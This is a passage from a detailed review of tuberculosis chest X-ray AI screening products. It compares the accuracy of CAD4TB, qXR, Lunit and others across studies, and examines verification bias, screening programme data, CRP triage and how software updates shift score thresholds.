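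Specificity was low for every product in the migrant study, and also for the expert radiologists, who had 98.3% sensitivity but only 13.7% specificity. This was mostly because doctors had generally asked for sputum only when an X-ray already looked suspicious, so 91% of the people without tuberculosis had an abnormal X-ray. Khan and colleagues tested the same versions of qXR and CAD4TB on 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi. The review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports that they found specificities of 75% for qXR and 69% for CAD4TB, with 93% sensitivity for both. The specificity of qXR was more than 40 percentage points higher in Karachi than among the migrants, and its sensitivity was slightly higher too.

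Gelaw and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the radiologists' opinion instead of sputum tests as the reference standard. CAD4TB rose from last place to tie with Lunit for first, both with an AUC of 0.87, while qXR had 0.81. The researchers suggest that CAD4TB may be better at finding old, healed tuberculosis, which a radiologist marks as suspicious but a culture does not confirm. Alternatively, its developers might have trained it mainly on radiologists' readings. In either case, agreement with radiologists is the wrong target for a programme whose next step is a sputum test.

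*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering seven products in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Viet Nam. At 90% sensitivity, the products' specificities ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest, and qXR and Lunit also reached 70%. In a preliminary analysis of five of the products, CAD4TB led the others by 3.5 to 9 percentage points, differences too large to be chance.

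### How the rankings change

The next table ranks the products by AUC, except in the last column, which ranks them by specificity at 90% sensitivity. A dash means the product was not in the study.

| Product | Dhaka (of 5) | Viet Nam (of 12) | US-bound migrants (of 3) | South Africa (of 12) | Seven countries (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 3 | joint 1 | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
| qXR | 1 | joint 1 | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
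| CAD4TB | 2 | joint 1 | 3 | 6–9 | 1 |
| JF CXR | joint 4 | 5 | – | 4 | – |
| Genki | – | 4 | – | 6–9 | 4–7 |
| InferRead | joint 4 | 6 | – | 6–9 | 4–7 |
| ChestEye | – | 7 | – | 6–9 | – |
| XrayAME | – | joint 9 | – | 11–12 | – |
| RADIFY | – | – | – | 11–12 | 4–7 |

Lunit and qXR ranked in the top three in every study. CAD4TB ranked first in one study and no better than sixth in another. Some of the differences in rank come from software updates, since the migrant study used older versions of CAD4TB and qXR than the studies in Dhaka, Viet Nam and South Africa.

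Updates cannot explain the most striking reversal, because it involves the same versions of both products. In Dhaka, CAD4TB version 7 had a higher AUC than Lunit version 4.9, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a thousand trillion. In South Africa, Lunit was significantly better. Both results are probably correct for the people studied. A significance test estimates whether a difference would persist among more patients of the same kind, X-rayed and tested in the same way. A programme manager in Peru cannot use it to predict which product will do better there. That prediction depends on the number of places studied, which is still small, rather than the number of X-rays.

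Nobody has established what caused the reversal, but several differences between the two studies could have contributed. Nearly everyone in Dhaka had symptoms, while 57% of the South African cases had none. HIV was more common in South Africa, and the reference standard there included culture. All the Dhaka images came from one model of X-ray machine made by Delft Imaging, which also makes CAD4TB. If Delft had developed CAD4TB partly on images from its own machines, the software would have had an advantage, but the study could not test this.

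With so many patients, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. In Dhaka, qXR's AUC of 0.908 was significantly higher than CAD4TB's 0.903, but in practice the difference meant about 14 fewer false referrals per 1,000 people without tuberculosis. InferRead and JF CXR-1 were the only pair in Dhaka that did not differ significantly. In Viet Nam, where only 133 people had tuberculosis, Genki, JF CXR-1 and InferRead had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78, not significantly lower than the leaders' 0.82.

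Lunit, qXR and CAD4TB all had an AUC of 0.82 in Viet Nam and were level at a sensitivity of 82%. When the researchers raised sensitivity to 95.5%, to match the experienced reader, Lunit flagged 551 of the 899 people without tuberculosis and qXR flagged 461. Lunit fell to sixth place, behind JF CXR-1 and ChestEye. A programme that wants to miss almost nobody should look at the results for 95.5% sensitivity.

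Later studies have added little to the ranking. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 people in South Africa who lived with someone with drug-resistant tuberculosis. The AUCs for detecting tuberculosis at the start of the study were 0.87 for CAD4TB, 0.88 for qXR and 0.91 for Lunit. Only 23 people had the disease at that point, too few for the study to detect differences this small.

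In 2021, WHO's panel noted that it had no data on how well the software tells one lung disease from another. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* provides such data for three products, which were run on X-rays of patients with lung diseases other than tuberculosis. qXR flagged 29% of them as possible tuberculosis, Lunit 24% and DrAid 2%. For silicosis, a disease caused by breathing in mineral dust, the rates were 90% for qXR, 60% for Lunit and 40% for DrAid, which matters to programmes that screen miners. DrAid's overall specificity of 98% does not show that it is the better product without its sensitivity at the same threshold, because a high threshold alone can produce high specificity. DrAid also classed five of 59 X-rays from patients with cancer in the lungs as normal, compared with two for Lunit and one for qXR.

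### Past tuberculosis, age, HIV and the X-ray machine

Every study that compared the two groups found that the software does worse in people who have had tuberculosis before than in people who haven't. In Dhaka, all five products did worse, and chance is not a plausible explanation for any of the declines. In Viet Nam, six of the seven best products did worse. qXR's AUC was 0.86 in people with no history of the disease and 0.73 in people with one, and ChestEye's fell from 0.79 to 0.63. InferRead's decline, from 0.78 to 0.71, could have been chance.

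In the South African study, the researchers set separate thresholds for people with and without a history of tuberculosis, so that qXR had 90% sensitivity in both groups. Its specificity was 66% in people who had never had the disease and 33% in people who had, probably because of old scars. A clinic using these thresholds would therefore refer 67 of every 100 former patients who no longer have tuberculosis for another test, compared with 34 of every 100 people who never had it.

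Changing the threshold does not solve this problem. Worodria and colleagues found that choosing a threshold for each population generally improved results, but not for people with a history of tuberculosis, people with HIV or people aged 50 and over. Codlin and colleagues suggest that an experienced human might read the X-rays of former patients instead. That would mean reading many X-rays at screening events like theirs, where a third of the people in the study were former patients.

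Older people are also harder to screen accurately. All five products in Dhaka did worse in people over 60 than in younger adults. In South Africa, every one of the 12 products except RADIFY did worse in people aged 55 and over than in people under 35. In Viet Nam, the difference was significant only for CAD4TB and JF CXR-1. The South African team notes that age and past tuberculosis are probably related, because older people have had more time to catch the disease and to acquire other lung scars. Past tuberculosis may therefore explain part of the effect of age.

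There is much less evidence about HIV, which can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. The Dhaka team did not test for it. Only two people in the Vietnamese study and 18 in the migrant study were known to have it. In South Africa, most products had lower AUCs in people with HIV, but none of the differences was significant. This is weak evidence that the products work equally well in people with HIV, because only 65 of the people with tuberculosis were known to have HIV, and the researchers did not know the HIV status of another 43. The results of the seven-country study, which included about 500 people with HIV, are more worrying. In its preliminary analysis, no product had a specificity above 53% at 90% sensitivity, even with a threshold chosen for this group.

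Results for men and women are inconsistent. JF CXR-1 performed significantly better in men in Dhaka. In Viet Nam, its AUC was higher in women (0.82 against 0.74), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The seven best products in Viet Nam had similar AUCs in people with and without symptoms.

The X-ray machine may also affect performance. The makers of the seven best products in Viet Nam all said that their software worked with any machine. The images came from two types of machine, and ChestEye's AUC was 0.77 with one and 0.65 with the other, while Genki's was 0.81 and 0.72. But the researchers tested seven products for five kinds of difference, and one or two of those 35 tests would be expected to look significant by chance. Genki's result is weak enough to be one of these, but ChestEye's is harder to dismiss. The two types were also used on different groups of people,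 with tuberculosis in about 19% of one group and 6% of the other, so the differences in AUC may be due to the patients rather than the machines.

Other studies give less information on this point because of how the researchers chose their images. The Dhaka study used only one machine. In the migrant study, the researchers followed CAD4TB's instructions and first tried it on images from 13 machine models, then kept only X-rays from the ten models that passed. This should have helped CAD4TB, but it still came last. The result also doesn't cover the three models that failed. Many clinics in poorer countries still use older analogue machines, as *Bridging the analog divide* notes, but most comparisons have used only digital images.

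### Companies that stay out

Codlin and colleagues found 16 companies with suitable software. Quibim and Zebra Medical Vision did not sign an agreement, and JLK and RadiSen signed but later withdrew. JLK and RadiSen also declined to take part in the South African comparison, so buyers have no results for their software from either of the two comparisons with the most products.

A company might refuse to take part because it knows its product is weak, because it is about to replace the product, or because it has no staff to spare for the installation, and an outsider cannot tell which. If weak products are more likely to stay out, the published results will make the market look better than it is. For example, if 8 of 16 products are good enough for a programme to use and 4 of the other 8 stay out, two thirds of the products in the study will be good, compared with half of those on sale. Some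 very weak products did enter the Vietnamese study, so refusal does not remove all of them. But a buyer should treat a product with no independent results as untested, however well its competitors did.

Companies can also choose when to take part. The maker of Nexus came forward as soon as its product was on sale, and it doesn't have to enter the next comparison if a later version is worse. Evaluators can do little about this while they depend on companies for the software. All five companies in the Dhaka study let the researchers use their products for free. The researchers say the companies had no influence on the work, and the unflattering results for some of them support this, but a company that dislikes its result can refuse next time. Evaluators could avoid this problem by buying an ordinary licence, provided it let them publish their results.

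Published studies also focus heavily on CAD4TB. The South African team searched for studies from 2012 to May 2024 that had tested commercial products against culture or Xpert, and found 18. Fifteen covered CAD4TB, and only two covered any product other than CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit. Three of the 18 had authors with a commercial interest in CAD4TB. A buyer who simply counts favourable papers will favour CAD4TB, which has been on the market longest.

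Studies by developers can still be useful. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024), which Google publishes among its own research, tested two AI systems on 1,978 newly recruited adults, so their X-rays could not have been used to develop the software. But a developer decides which version to test and when, and has little reason to include a competing product that might do better. Nexus uses a model from Google Research, so its second place in South Africa is stronger evidence for that approach than another study by Google would be, even if the two tests used different versions.

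The evaluators are also a small group. Claudia Denkinger of Heidelberg University Hospital co-authored the South African, migrant and seven-country studies. In the South African paper, she declares research grants from FIND and WHO and a seat on WHO's Technical Advisory Group on tuberculosis diagnostics, which later decided which six products met WHO's standards. None of this gives her a stake in any product, but it does mean that the studies are less independent of one another than of the vendors, so a mistaken assumption about, say, the choice of patients could affect several of them.

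## Results from screening programmes and the cases they cannot count

The product comparisons used stored X-rays. Screening programmes that use the software every day examine far more people but learn less about each one, because they seldom test anyone who scores below the threshold.

### What a programme can measure

A programme can use its own records to calculate the positive predictive value, the referral rate (the share of screened people the software flags) and the yield (cases found per person screened). Managers need all three to plan laboratory work and budgets.

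Between July 2025 and March 2026, a programme in the slums of Delhi held 3,566 screening camps and X-rayed 168,568 people, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). Software from Qure.ai, the maker of qXR, flagged 18,377 of them, or 10.9%. Of those flagged, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed tuberculosis in 877. The programme found one case for every 192 people screened, and 5.2% of the people it tested had the disease, close to the 5% that WHO wants under its 2025 profiles.

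In clinics, a much larger share of the people flagged may have the disease. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening*, qXR read 2,745 X-rays that three public health facilities in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh had taken for any reason. It flagged 363 patients (13%), and 162 of them (45%) had tuberculosis. The referral rate was similar to Delhi's, but the share of people with the disease was more than eight times as high. Most of the gap probably arises because people who need an X-ray at a clinic are more likely to be ill than people who attend a camp. The Chhattisgarh figure also includes patients whom doctors diagnosed without a positive laboratory test.

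Neither programme can calculate the software's sensitivity. In Delhi, 150,191 people scored below the threshold, and the programme offered sputum tests only to people above it. If 0.1% of the 150,191 had tuberculosis, the software missed about 150 cases and its sensitivity was about 86%. If 0.5% had it, the software missed about 750 and its sensitivity was about 56%. Both calculations assume that the 1,511 flagged people who did not complete a test had tuberculosis as often as those who did. The programme's records would look the same in either case. Specificity is easier to estimate, at about 90% in both scenarios, because even 750 missed cases are a tiny part of the group below the threshold.

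The Pioneer's account of the study, which appeared in the *Indian Journal of Tuberculosis* in August 2026, omits the software version and threshold, which a reader would need to compare the Delhi results with the product tests. The newspaper reports that the programme screened all residents aged 15 and over, but the slum clusters have an estimated 1.83 million people, and the camps X-rayed about 9% of that number. Even allowing for children, most residents cannot have come, and tuberculosis may have been more or less common among those who stayed away than among those who came.

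The Union's *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India* puts the prevalence of tuberculosis in Delhi at 747 per 100,000. At that rate, about 1,260 of the people screened would have had the disease, and the programme would have found 70% of them. The 70% figure is not a reliable estimate of sensitivity, because the citywide prevalence may not apply to slum residents who chose to attend a camp. The Union, an international lung-health organisation, helped to run the programme and calls itself the leading advocate of population-wide screening. Its researchers carried out the study with Delhi's health authorities, so the evaluation was not independent.

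### Verification bias

Researchers sometimes calculate sensitivity using only people who had a sputum test. The estimate is wrong when X-ray results affected who was tested.

Suppose 100 people in a screened population have tuberculosis. The programme tests 80 of them because they have symptoms or because a doctor finds their X-ray suspicious. The other 20 feel well and have faint marks on their X-rays or none at all, so they go home untested. Researchers later run a CAD product on all the X-rays.

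| | Tested | Not tested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged by the software | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 25% | 77% |

The researchers can see only the first column, so they report a sensitivity of 90% when the true figure is 77%, an error called verification bias.

Estimates of specificity usually err in the opposite direction and are too low. Suppose another 1,000 people do not have tuberculosis, and the programme tests only the 200 with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. If the software flags 80 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, its specificity is 60% among the people tested but 88% overall.

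*A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam* reports that 96.6% of 22,598 people with confirmed tuberculosis had an X-ray that suggested the disease. The programme used abnormal X-rays to choose people for molecular testing, so someone with tuberculosis and a normal-looking X-ray had little chance of being counted, and the figure does not measure sensitivity. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* gives a lower average of 83% across 17 surveys. Such surveys typically also collect sputum from people who have symptoms but a normal X-ray, so they find some of the cases that X-rays miss. They usually do not test people who have neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, so 83% is probably still too high an estimate of sensitivity.

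A test library built from such a programme has the same problem. In the example, it would hold the 80 tested cases and none of the other 20, so most products would look more sensitive than they are in use. Keeping the images from vendors does not correct this.

The library could also rank products in the wrong order. Suppose a second product flags 70 of the 80 tested cases and 14 of the 20 untested ones. It finds 84 of the 100 cases, seven more than the first product, but ranks second in the library because its sensitivity there is only 87.5%. It is better at detecting faint disease, but the library lacks the X-rays that would show this. The South African comparison of 12 products has this weakness because the survey behind it did not test everyone. The Dhaka study tested everyone, so it largely avoids the problem.

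A programme can estimate how many cases it misses by testing a random sample of people below the threshold. In Delhi, testing one in 20 of these people would have taken about 7,500 extra tests, on top of the 16,866 the programme did. If 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, the sample would contain seven or eight cases, each representing 20 in the whole group. By chance, it could easily contain four or twelve instead, which would put the estimate of missed cases at 80 or 240.

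### Studies that tested people more fully

*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) combined data from five community studies in South Africa on 501 people whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by culture or Xpert Ultra and 938 people who were negative on both tests. CAD4TB version 7 had an AUC of 0.83. At a commonly used threshold of 50, it missed 190 of the 501 cases (62% sensitivity) and flagged 10% of the people without tuberculosis (90% specificity). At a threshold of 5, it missed 48 cases but flagged 55% of the people without tuberculosis.

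The true sensitivity may be lower still. Two of the five studies tested sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, and the other three concentrated on people with symptoms or a high risk of tuberculosis. The software was also less accurate in people with HIV (an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 in people without HIV) and in people without symptoms (0.79, compared with 0.85).

The missed cases might matter less if they were not infectious. In a smaller group who had additional tests, 44 people were probably infectious. CAD4TB flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 10. However, a cavity on the X-ray was one of the signs used to classify people as infectious, and the software is likely to be good at finding cavities. Scott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

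They also modelled what would happen if a programme screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom had tuberculosis.

| Who gets an Xpert Ultra test | Tests | Cases found | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $4,698 |
| People above a threshold of 5 | 5,545 | 59 | $3,745 |
| People above a threshold of 24 | 2,987 | 50 | $2,940 |
| People above a threshold of 50 | 1,082 | 40 | $2,207 |

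A threshold of 50 has the lowest cost per case found but misses the most cases, leaving 60 people with tuberculosis undiagnosed. A funder who looks only at cost per case would choose it. Lowering the threshold to 5 would find 19 more cases for about $131,000, or $6,900 each, and testing everyone would find another six at about $14,200 each. The model does not include the cost of treating anyone the undiagnosed people infect.

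Even testing everyone finds only 65 of the 100 cases in this model, because a single sputum test misses many. In the South African household-contact study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, researchers asked all 483 participants for up to three sputum samples, whatever their X-rays showed. Only 60% could cough up a sample unaided, but 96% could after breathing in a salt-water mist. A single Xpert test on an unaided sample, roughly what a routine programme offers, found only seven of the 23 people who had tuberculosis at the start.

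At their usual thresholds, Lunit flagged 20 of the 23, CAD4TB 16 and qXR 13. Only six of the 20 people Lunit flagged were among the seven whom the single sample could confirm. A routine programme using Lunit would therefore have recorded six cases and counted the other 14 people, who also had tuberculosis, as false alarms. The study used an older Xpert cartridge, and Ultra might have confirmed more of them.

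Some people who scored above the threshold but had a negative routine test later developed tuberculosis. By the end of the study, after about five years, 30–35% of this group had been diagnosed with the disease, either from the extra samples or later. The proportion would probably be lower in Delhi, where most people had not recently lived with a tuberculosis patient. Still, some of the roughly 16,000 people there who were flagged and tested negative may have been ill.

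*PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* covers 250 people without symptoms or HIV from the same group of household contacts, so it is not independent evidence. They had PET–CT scans, which show lung damage and inflammation in much more detail than X-rays. Doctors treated 18 for tuberculosis, six at the start and 12 later. At the start, ten of the 18 scored below the threshold on CAD4TB, ten on qXR and eight on Lunit.

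The software could not have caught all of these cases. For each product, four of the people below the threshold had no sign of current or past tuberculosis on the PET–CT scan either, and all four were diagnosed later. The others did have such signs, so CAD4TB may have missed six people, qXR six and Lunit four. Some of the signs may have been too small to show on an X-ray.

Another South African team tested the sputum of 979 household contacts and also concluded that X-rays are inadequate for finding tuberculosis in people without symptoms, according to Lokmat Times' *Chest X-rays inadequate to detect asymptomatic TB among household contacts* (2025).

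### Adding a C-reactive protein test

C-reactive protein (CRP) levels in the blood rise with inflammation. A finger-prick CRP test is cheaper than Xpert, so it might reduce the cost of screening by ruling out some of the people whom the software flags. Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination*, tried this with 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa.

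Two rules were applied to each person's X-ray. Under the software-only rule, everyone who scored above a CAD4TB threshold chosen for about 90% sensitivity had an Xpert Ultra test. The combined rule used a lower threshold, chosen for about 95% sensitivity. People with very high scores went straight to Xpert Ultra, while those with scores between the threshold and that very high range had a CRP test first, and had Xpert Ultra only if their CRP was above 5 milligrams per litre.

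The two rules together found 73 cases among people with complete data. The software-only rule found 69 and the combined rule found 60. The combined rule's lower starting threshold added four cases, but 13 people with tuberculosis had too little CRP to qualify for the Xpert test. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points. The loss was 12.3 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 23.0, so the combined rule failed.

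The combined rule also cost more, at $7,486 per case compared with $5,454. The trial's figures imply that it needed about 6,600 CRP tests to avoid about 1,700 Xpert tests, and the savings did not cover the cost of the extra equipment and staff. The household-contact study had already given reason to doubt CRP. Among participants without symptoms or HIV, CRP had an AUC of 0.75 for detecting tuberculosis, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for the three CAD products, although only six of these participants had the disease at the start.

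CRP may be more useful in clinics, where more patients have symptoms and inflammation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (2026) examined adults in five countries who had been coughing for at least two weeks. Reither and colleagues report that the study found better accuracy when CAD software followed a CRP test, but they do not consider its results comparable with their own because the patients and the order of the tests differed.

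People who were negative under both rules had no Xpert test, so the total number of cases, N, is unknown, and the trial does not show that CAD4TB has a sensitivity of 69 out of 73, or 94.5%. The combined rule's sensitivity is 60/N and CAD4TB's is 69/N, so their ratio is 0.87 whatever N is. After the researchers adjusted for country, the ratio was 0.86, which means the combined rule found about 14% fewer cases than CAD4TB.

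The loss in percentage points does depend on N. It is 12.3 points if there were only 73 cases but 7.5 points if there were 120, so the ratio is safer to apply elsewhere. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* explains that the comparison works because both rules cover the same people. Evaluators could compare two products, or two versions of one product, in the same way by testing everyone either one flags. They would learn which finds more cases, but not how many both miss.

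The trial could not count cases among people who never had an X-ray. Of the 32,083 adults in the visited households, 36% were absent. More than half of the absent adults were men, who generally have tuberculosis more often than women. The main findings also exclude "trace" results on Xpert Ultra. Of the 35 people with a trace result, 21 later tested positive at a health facility.

### What goes wrong in use

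The researchers had to reset the thresholds soon after the trial began, because CAD4TB's scores depended heavily on the X-ray equipment. The South African site used a machine on a trailer, and the Lesotho site used a portable one. Even after the reset, the software-only rule selected 30% of people in Lesotho for an Xpert test, compared with 9% in South Africa. Part of this gap may be because the participants in Lesotho were older and more of them had worked as miners.

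Many of the problems operators report are more mundane. Creswell and colleagues, describing programmes in several countries, note that cloud software needs a stable connection fast enough to upload large images, so it cannot be used in parts of rural Nigeria and in some Peruvian prisons. A screening event can use more than 5 gigabytes of data, so staff who pay by volume have to make sure they do not run out of credit. When the software goes down, screening can stall, especially if nobody on site can read X-rays.

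Software that runs offline avoids the connection problem but needs an expensive laptop, and a queue builds up if X-rays arrive faster than the software can process them. Large programmes are still possible. Pakistan has screened more than 2 million people with CAD software through networked mobile units.

Operators also change thresholds during a campaign. Creswell and colleagues report that programmes value being able to raise the threshold when laboratories are overloaded and lower it when they can run more tests. This is sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a programme finds fewer cases in March than in February, the cause may be less tuberculosis or a higher threshold.

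Some programmes check the software's threshold by having people read the same X-rays and testing anyone the reader or the software flags. If the people flagged only by the reader turn out not to have tuberculosis, the programme concludes that the software is as sensitive as the reader. This check can reveal a threshold that is much too high, but it cannot find the cases that both miss.

Most vendors prefer to run their software in the cloud, partly because it is easier to upgrade there. The version may therefore change during a screening campaign.

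## Comparisons of old and new versions of one product

A software update may change which people a programme refers, even if its staff change nothing. Few programmes run old and new versions side by side, so researchers usually measure an update's effect by running both on the same stored X-rays. They have done this for CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR, the three products WHO evaluated for its 2021 recommendation.

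### Two updates in Dhaka

Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, used 12,890 X-rays from the same Dhaka screening centres as the five-product comparison. They chose 4,308 people with a positive Xpert test and 8,582 with a negative one, all of whom had symptoms. The software ran on the Stop TB Partnership's server, and the developers had no access to the images.

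Both updates improved the ranking of patients. CAD4TB's AUC rose from 0.823 in version 6 to 0.903 in version 7, and qXR's rose from 0.872 in version 2 to 0.906 in version 3. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB's specificity rose from 61.4% to 72.8%, or 114 fewer false referrals per 1,000 people without tuberculosis. qXR's specificity rose from 66.8% to 74.2%. Only the new versions met WHO's 2014 minimum of 70%.

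CAD4TB's scores also changed. The median rose from 81 to 97 for people with tuberculosis and fell from 53 to 10 for people without it. The threshold that gave 90% sensitivity dropped from 62 to 50. A programme using version 6 with a threshold of 60 would have found 92% of cases and avoided 43% of Xpert tests. If it had kept that threshold after the update, it would have found 88% and avoided 55%. Although the new version was better, at that threshold it would have missed 120 of every 1,000 people with tuberculosis, up from 80.

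These savings apply to the study sample, in which a third of people had tuberculosis. At the 19% prevalence the researchers assumed for their model, the same settings would avoid roughly 50% and 64% of tests.

The programme could have had most of the benefit in both sensitivity and specificity by lowering its threshold to 44. At that threshold, version 7 found 91.5% of cases, and its specificity was about 70%, still well above version 6's.

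Users of qXR would not have needed to adjust anything for the new version. The threshold for 90% sensitivity was 61 in the old version and 60 in the new one. With a threshold of 50, both versions found about 93% of cases, while the share of tests avoided rose from 51% to 58%. Many scores changed, and the median for people without tuberculosis fell from 29 to 12, but most of the changes were far below any threshold a programme would use.

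### Three versions in KwaZulu-Natal

Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) reported a less encouraging result in *CAD4TB software updates*. They ran versions 5, 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays of 9,912 people who attended a mobile health camp in a rural district of KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Sputum tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them.

| CAD4TB version | AUC | Median score | People referred at a threshold of 40 | Cases missed at a threshold of 40 | Threshold for about 80% sensitivity |
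|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 28 | 27% | 20 of 99 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 35 | 46% | 11 of 99 | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 11 | 10% | 33 of 99 | 20 |

The AUC hardly changed between versions, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. But at a threshold of 40, sensitivity was 79.8% in version 5, 88.9% in version 6 and 66.7% in version 7. A programme that switched from version 6 to version 7 and kept the threshold at 40 would have referred about 3,500 fewer people and missed 22 more cases.

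The programme's managers might have been pleased with the update, because the share of referred people with confirmed tuberculosis would have risen from about 2% to more than 6%, and the laboratory would have had less than a quarter as much work. But the 22 extra missed cases would not appear in the programme's records.

A small change in the threshold can matter as much as a change of version. Raising version 6's threshold from 40 to 47 cut referrals from 46% of participants to 24%, but the software missed six more cases.

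### Why scores change when the ranking does not

Current CAD products use neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values. A developer trains the network by adjusting these values until X-rays labelled as tuberculosis tend to get high scores and other X-rays tend to get low ones. This training does not give any particular score, such as 40, a fixed meaning.

Suppose a developer retrains the network with many more X-rays of healed scars, labelled as free of tuberculosis. The new network may give lower scores to all mildly abnormal lungs, including some with early disease. If the worst lungs still score highest and the clearest lowest, the order of patients and the AUC will change little, but fewer people will score above 40.

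Fehr and colleagues note that a new threshold may also be necessary if a developer changes the reference standard used to label the training data, for example from radiologists' opinions to sputum results. Scores can also shift if the developer changes how the software converts the network's output into a number from 0 to 100.

Version 6 of CAD4TB was the first to use deep learning (a neural network with many layers), according to AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD accurately detects tuberculosis on chest x-rays*. Some change in scores from version 5 was therefore to be expected. But the median score in KwaZulu-Natal changed much more between versions 6 and 7, falling from 35 to 11. A buyer therefore cannot predict how much scores will change from how large a technical change seems.

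In Dhaka, version 7 pushed most scores towards the two ends of the scale, so the exact threshold mattered less. *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a Stop TB Partnership training module for screening programmes, gives preliminary figures from a comparison of the two versions. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 cut version 6's sensitivity from 97% to 80%, but version 7's only from 90% to 85%. Version 7's sensitivity fell more in KwaZulu-Natal, from 80% to 67% when the threshold went up from 20 to 40.

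### Why version 7 improved more in Dhaka

Chance could explain the different results. The KwaZulu-Natal study had only 99 people with tuberculosis, compared with 4,308 in the Dhaka study, so its estimates are much less precise. Its 95% confidence intervals for the AUC are 0.73 to 0.84 for version 6 and 0.75 to 0.85 for version 7. A study of this size could easily miss an improvement of 0.03 or 0.04, but it would probably have detected one of 0.08, as in Dhaka.

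The same problem affects a comparison that seems to favour version 6. With thresholds set for about 80% sensitivity, version 6 had a specificity of 62.6% and version 7 had 56.6%. Thousands of people without tuberculosis contributed to these specificities, but each threshold depends on the scores of the 20 or so cases that fall below it. A different sample of 99 patients might have led to different thresholds, and so to different specificities.

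The patients also differed. Everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, and private doctors had referred three quarters of them. The people in KwaZulu-Natal had come to a camp offering general health checks, and only 1% had confirmed tuberculosis, so those with the disease probably had fainter signs of it on average. Researchers in KwaZulu-Natal counted a positive culture or Xpert Ultra result as tuberculosis, while those in Dhaka had only the older, less sensitive Xpert test. If version 7 improved mainly at telling obvious tuberculosis from other abnormalities, its gains would be smaller among people with faint signs of the disease.

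Verification bias may also affect the KwaZulu-Natal results, because version 5 scores partly determined who was tested. The camp asked people for sputum if they had symptoms or a version 5 score above 25. Of the 9,912 participants, 5,594 met at least one of these conditions and 4,976 produced a sample. Fehr and colleagues could calculate accuracy only for those 4,976.

The figures imply that version 7 flagged many people who were never asked for sputum at the camp. At a threshold of 20, it flagged about 3,320 participants, of whom about 2,200 had sputum results. At most 618 of the remaining 1,120 or so could have been asked for sputum and failed to produce it, so at least 500 had no symptoms and a low version 5 score.

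If 1% of those 500 had tuberculosis, version 7 would have found five cases that version 5 missed. Version 7 would then have found 84 of 104 cases and version 5 79, instead of 79 of 99 each. But verification bias also lowers version 5's measured specificity, so its overall effect on the comparison is unclear. The bias explains less about versions 6 and 7, since neither decided who was tested.

Version 7's advantage probably holds in southern Africa too. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 6 and 7 on X-rays of 6,524 people from South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, and specificity at 90% sensitivity from 55% to 65%.

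The sample combined 1,220 clinic patients with symptoms, whom researchers had asked for sputum whatever their X-ray showed, and 5,304 people from Lesotho's national survey, which had mainly tested people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 in the clinic group and from 0.83 to 0.85 in the survey group. Both improvements were statistically significant. Among the South African clinic patients, the AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.91. These patients probably came from KwaZulu-Natal, since its health department approved the study.

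The most likely explanation is therefore that version 7 is also somewhat better in places like rural KwaZulu-Natal, but 99 cases were too few to show it. The smaller improvement in the Lesotho survey is also consistent with the update helping less when disease is faint.

This evidence is less independent of the developer than the studies in Dhaka and KwaZulu-Natal. One of the researchers, Keelin Murphy of Radboud University Medical Center, which developed CAD4TB according to AuntMinnie, ran both versions offline. The researchers state that none of the X-rays had been used to train the software, and they declare no competing interests. Murphy also led an earlier evaluation in which version 6 outperformed all previous versions. In KwaZulu-Natal, however, versions 5 and 6 had nearly the same AUC.

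### The same update, different changes in threshold

A programme cannot simply copy the threshold change from another country. To keep 90% sensitivity when moving from version 6 to version 7, the threshold had to fall from 62 to 50 in Dhaka, but from 52 to 21 in the study by Nzimande and colleagues. Subtracting 12, as in Dhaka, would have put the southern African threshold at 40, almost twice the required 21.

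The update also changed which groups needed separate thresholds. With version 6, a threshold of 51 or 52 gave 90% sensitivity whether or not people had had tuberculosis before. With version 7, the same sensitivity required a threshold of 38 for former patients and 16 for everyone else. A single threshold of about 21 would refer many more former patients than necessary, while a threshold of 38 would miss more cases among everyone else.

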